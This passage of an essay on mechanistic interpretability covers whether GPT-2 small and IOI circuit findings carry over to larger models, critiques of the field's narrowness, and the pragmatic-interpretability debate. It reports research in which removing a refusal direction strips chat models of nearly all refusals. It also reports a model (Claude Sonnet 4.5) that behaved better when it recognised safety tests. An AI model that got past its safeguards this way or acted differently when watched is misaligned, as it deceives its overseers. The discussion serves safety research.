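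However, simpler techniques worked unusually well in GPT-2 small. One technique subtracts the average activation for one answer from the average for the other, then changes the model along that single direction. On a scale where 1 means the answers didn't change and 0 means they all reversed, this scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small and more than 0.94 in every other model. In GPT-2 small, 13 directions at the repeated name were enough to meet the study's standard, while GPT-2 medium needed 64, Qwen2.5 needed 200 and Gemma-2 needed 448. In GPT-2 large and LLaMA-3.1, directions at that position alone never met it. The larger models' longer activation vectors can't account for the whole difference, because GPT-2 medium's are only a third longer than GPT-2 small's.

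A newcomer who tried the simple technique on GPT-2 small would have had partial success and might reasonably have expected better results on a larger model. Similarly, in the BlackboxNLP competition, one method scored nearly perfectly on GPT-2 small but not on Qwen-2.5. In both cases, researchers could still run the method on the new model, but its results on GPT-2 small were a poor guide to how well it would do.

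Some findings that carried over between larger models could not have been made in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had reported that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations. He and colleagues confirmed this in the five of their models that refused most harmful requests. These models initially refused 65% to 91% of such requests, and removing the right direction reduced this to at most 1.4%. GPT-2 small was not trained to refuse requests, so it has no comparable behavior to study.

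### Whether the complaint is fair

Critics are right that findings about individual heads in small models did not carry over, but this is the least damaging version of their complaint. Heads change roles within a single training run, and there was never a good reason to expect head 9.9 to have the same role in Llama as in GPT-2 small. This would be a serious problem only if people had reused lists of heads from GPT-2 small in other models without checking them, and none of these studies found anyone doing so.

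The complaint is mostly wrong about the three-step outline of the IOI algorithm. The outline held in Pythia models over 20 times the size of GPT-2 small, although the details changed. Researchers in these studies checked it step by step only in the Pythia family, however. The evidence also covers just a few simple tasks, and the results on word meanings suggest that the IOI outline may have carried over unusually well.

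The complaint is strongest when it concerns how well methods perform. Several papers tested new circuit-finding methods only on GPT-2 small, and the later results on Qwen and other models show that this can make a method look much better than it is. Researchers who rerun everything on each new model avoid this problem. Trott argues that even if automated tools made such reruns so easy that findings no longer had to carry over between models, people would still need a theory of which models resemble one another, if only to make sense of the separate results.

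Nainani and colleagues' discovery is the best example here of a shared blind spot. For about two years, the standard test of the field's best-known circuit contained a flaw that the standard prompts could not reveal, and other researchers judged their own methods against that circuit during that time. The flaw probably did little practical damage, because it didn't change which heads mattered on ordinary prompts. But researchers would probably have found it sooner, on the same model, if they had varied their prompts earlier, so the narrow choice of prompts did more to hide the flaw than the choice of GPT-2 small.

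The same familiarity made several of these tests possible. Nainani and colleagues could derive a specific prediction from a published algorithm and show that it was wrong. Tigges and colleagues chose IOI for their most detailed analysis because it had the most thoroughly described circuit of their four tasks. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) uses IOI as its main task for the same reason, comparing circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

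*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) describes a test in the opposite direction, from large models to GPT-2 small. The researchers had developed a way to predict how a model reacts when they disturb some of its heads, using four models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small and components they had picked themselves. To check that their own choices hadn't produced the result, they used the IOI circuit, whose heads other people had already identified and labelled.

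## The dispute over narrow problems and shared examples

Researchers have argued since early 2023 about whether the field studies too narrow a set of problems, but critics have never mainly blamed tutorials. Some blame the habits of a close-knit community, others blame how conferences reward papers, and Nanda, the field's best-known teacher, blames out-of-date reading.

### Casper's critique and the replies

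Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made the most detailed early criticism in a series of 12 posts. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023), he described interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety as a small community based at a few organisations and connected by personal ties and one online forum. Much of the community worked on a few approaches, such as circuits and probing. He cited a survey he had co-written, which covered more than 300 works. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on this community's work. These counts reflect how much other research there was, but they don't measure how concentrated the community's own work was.

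Casper thought this isolation had already led to duplicated work. Since 2012, machine learning researchers had used "entanglement" for the way networks mix several concepts in the same neurons. Safety researchers later studied much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and at first cited little of the earlier research.

Casper's objection to toy tasks applies directly to IOI. He argued that to explain a network, researchers first have to guess what program it might be running and then test the guess. Guessing is the hard part for most behaviours, but IOI can be solved with a simple recipe that anyone can quickly write down. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has such a simple solution. Success on IOI is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on a behaviour nobody knows how to program.

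He also suspected that some results depended on which tasks researchers had picked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in ten has a circuit neat enough to publish. A researcher who tries 20 tasks will probably find at least one:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Readers who see only the success may conclude that models are usually easy to explain. Casper wanted researchers to say in their papers how they had chosen the task. He did praise the IOI paper's tests, and thought the paper came closer than similar ones to the practical debugging he wanted.

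In the comments, one reader objected that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper agreed, but doubted that these toy problems would do the same, for two reasons. First, they were an easier kind of problem, because a person could guess the program. Second, six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. The second reason is stronger, although six years isn't long for basic research.

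Casper also thought the only mechanistic work worth prioritising was automating the search for explanations. A commenter found this too strict and suggested that human effort only had to grow much more slowly than the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. Moving from GPT-2 small to a model with 70 billion parameters would then take about a third more effort, instead of 565 times as much:

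log(70 billion) / log(124 million) ≈ 1.34

Later in 2023, ACDC automated the search for which components matter, but people still had to work out what those components do. By September 2025, Nanda reported that AI agents could do basic interpretability work, including finding a model's hidden goal in some tests.

Several readers agreed that interpretability research was isolated and saw the same problem in neighbouring areas of AI safety. Another thought that reinventing ideas could be valuable, but accepted that interpretability researchers had poor incentives to produce useful results.

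Casper mostly blamed community norms. He came closest to blaming teaching when he wrote that he had often heard people tell junior researchers to dive into projects instead of reading much. He didn't mention notebooks or GPT-2 small, and the early tutorials were too new to have contributed much to the narrowness he described, though they could have prolonged it.

In a May 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper called for a mix of engineering and basic science, with more engineering if powerful AI might arrive soon. He later worked with people he had criticised, co-writing a 2025 review with Nanda, Conmy and Heimersheim. The review has the same title as Nanda's table of problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

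### Nanda's warning about fads

Nanda's September 2025 guide warned newcomers that interpretability has fads. A subject becomes popular for a year or so, researchers make some progress and find many limitations, and then the field moves on. People catching up on the literature may not realise this, and Nanda often saw newcomers working on older subjects that he no longer considered productive. He gave these examples:

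- Small models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general solution long after memorising its training examples. He thought researchers had already learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable.
- Circuit-finding in the style of the IOI paper. Once researchers had a circuit, they often had no obvious next question, and the heads in it often had no single clear meaning. Nanda now wanted projects to use a circuit to discover something deeper about the model.
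- Incremental papers on sparse autoencoders, including some he had worked on. He thought this fad was nearly over, and expected more people to disagree with him about it.

He exempted first projects from this warning. It comes after his advice on throwaway projects, which are for learning and don't need to be original. He still recommends learning activation patching. On this view, a newcomer can reasonably start with an IOI-style circuit but should be wary of turning it into a longer project.

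Casper thought newcomers read too little research from other fields, while Nanda worried that some read this field's older papers and mistake them for its current priorities. Both could be right. Tutorials may have added to the problem Nanda describes. His own 2023 guide offered a walkthrough of the IOI paper and advised newcomers to extend published work, though he doesn't blame the guide.

His criticism is informative because calling these subjects fads makes some of his own papers and lessons look less important, and because he has seen many newcomers' projects. But he didn't count them. If, to use invented numbers, 300 people applied to work with him and 30 proposed an IOI-style circuit, he would see such proposals often even though 90% of applicants had proposed something else. Applicants may also choose subjects they associate with him. His description of the projects as "out of date"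 partly reflects his change of mind about reverse-engineering, so someone who still believed in that goal might consider them worthwhile.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda put more of the blame on the field's goals. He thought interpretability researchers had become fixed on a few narrow ideas of how their work could help, such as completely reverse-engineering a model to prove that it contains no deception.

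### Incentives and the 2025 workshop

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives in their May 2026 position paper. They argue that reviewers accept papers on new methods without requiring any practical use, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Much of the resulting research uses simplified tasks and small models. For example, many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single next token, as IOI does, while people use these models to write whole passages.

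This explanation could be true even if tutorials had no effect. It applies to experienced researchers as much as to beginners, so it could also help explain why established academics kept using IOI.

Their most specific figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable, meaning it did too little to inform decisions outside interpretability.

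That figure can't show how common the problem is across the field. People who submit to a workshop on practical use have presumably tried to make their work useful, so the share could be higher elsewhere. It also depends on the number of reviewers. If three people read each paper and judged it independently, each would have to flag only about 8% of papers to produce this result:

1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22

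The figure doesn't measure how many papers used small models, because a study of GPT-2 small could lead to a practical fix and a study of a much larger model could lead to nothing. It also isn't evidence about tutorials, because it doesn't separate newcomers from other authors.

Orgad and colleagues still want researchers to share tasks. They think machine learning matured partly by moving from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, a far harder collection of photographs. Researchers used the same tests but replaced them when the tests became too easy. Casper also wanted common benchmarks. The critics and the defenders of IOI therefore disagree mainly about which examples to share and how long to keep them.

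### The comparison with laboratory organisms

A shared example lets people check one another's work. If ten teams each test a different method on the same task, they can directly compare any two of the methods, which they couldn't do if each team used a different task.

A known answer also helps beginners find their own mistakes. Someone who repeats the IOI experiments and doesn't find the Name Mover Heads probably has a bug. That person couldn't tell whether a result on an unexplored task was a bug or a discovery. Learning takes less work too, because other people have already written the prompts, code and explanations.

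Familiar examples also make progress easier to judge. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compared his team's work at OpenAI with the IOI circuit. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one. But readers who know the IOI circuit can at least see what he claims to have improved.

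Wang and colleagues compared their work to biologists' research on model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice. A laboratory that studies fruit flies can use the strains, techniques and results of many others. (This is the ordinary sense of the term, unlike the deliberately flawed model that Baroni and Baker tried to train.)

Biologists have good reason to expect some findings about flies to apply to other animals, because all animals share ancestors and many genes. Language models don't share ancestors in this sense. Most have a similar design and learn to predict similar text, but that is a weaker reason to expect findings to carry over, and the tests on other models had mixed results.

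GPT-2 small is also more like one fly than a species. Everyone who downloads it gets the same weights, so researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same subject, which is an advantage over biology. But they can't tell from one model which of its features are typical. Stanford's retrained copies and the many versions of Pythia are closer to a laboratory population, because researchers can compare them with one another.

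The analogy works less well for the IOI task, which is more like a single trait than a species. Biologists use fruit flies to study heredity, development, sleep and much else. Biologists also use several standard species, partly because no one species suits every question. Fruit flies have no bones, so they are unsuitable for studying bone, and GPT-2 small is similarly unsuitable for studying how chat models refuse requests.

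Biologists often use animals because the same experiments on people would be dangerous or wrong. The main obstacles to experimenting on a large open model are cost and inconvenience, and services such as NDIF have reduced both. The analogy with biology therefore supports having a few well-studied models, but it is a weak argument for having only one model or for returning to the same task.

### Pragmatic work as the next default

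In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task", an objective test of their progress that they can run on current models. They try simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

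Nanda, Engels and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the vector itself might have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, but they doubt it.

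The team specifically excludes GPT-2 small from the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration. It considers tiny models so different from the most advanced ones that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It thinks projects on tiny models can still be good but need a more convincing reason. The team includes Nanda, McDougall and Conmy, so some of the people who did most to make GPT-2 small a standard example now recommend other settings for exploratory work.

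Newer guides could also create a standard set of methods. In his 2025 guide, Nanda already names a default family of models and a few starter projects, and he also mentors researchers. If most newcomers relied on probes, steering and reading models' written reasoning, they would again share blind spots.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues recognise that proxy tasks can mislead people. A lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test and still miss strategic deception. They also describe a problem with a study in which teams looked for a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could complete parts of the challenge by searching text. This resembles the flaw that Nainani and colleagues found in the standard test of the IOI circuit.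 The post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more generally that researchers have to choose between understanding a model and improving a score.

The pragmatic approach has some protection against becoming a monoculture because it doesn't prescribe one model or task, and it favours subjects that few people have explored. It also doesn't seem to dominate yet. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it. That is far fewer than attended that year's NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability, though many attendees won't have been full-time researchers in the field. Google DeepMind's team found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

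Gao published his defence of that ambition four days after the team's announcement. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from clues. Such understanding would help most when an honest model and a scheming one behave alike. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will keep working.

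He thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal, for example by replacing a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so there is far more room for improvement than on IOI in GPT-2 small.

This programme needs small models. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1 and thinks it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter wanted to understand one-layer models completely before adding layers. If every newcomer followed the pragmatic advice to avoid small models, few people would be left to try either idea.

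A sceptical commenter replied that nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter had once been more optimistic about getting fairly reliable answers, but pointed to self-repair and negative heads as practical obstacles. Wang and colleagues had found both in the IOI circuit, so the old example also gave reasons to doubt that researchers could fully explain a model.

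In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their discoveries, so asking every project to explain its expected benefits might discourage the most important work. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

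A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed the earlier approach's dominance on a culture of "genius worship". That is one person's judgement, but if it is right, changing the recommended projects won't be enough to broaden newcomers' methods. Newcomers who defer to the same few people could all move to pragmatic work, then move on again when those people change their minds.

The field shows some signs of variety. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers as having given up hope of finding one technique that explains everything. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 ICML workshop to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious sides.
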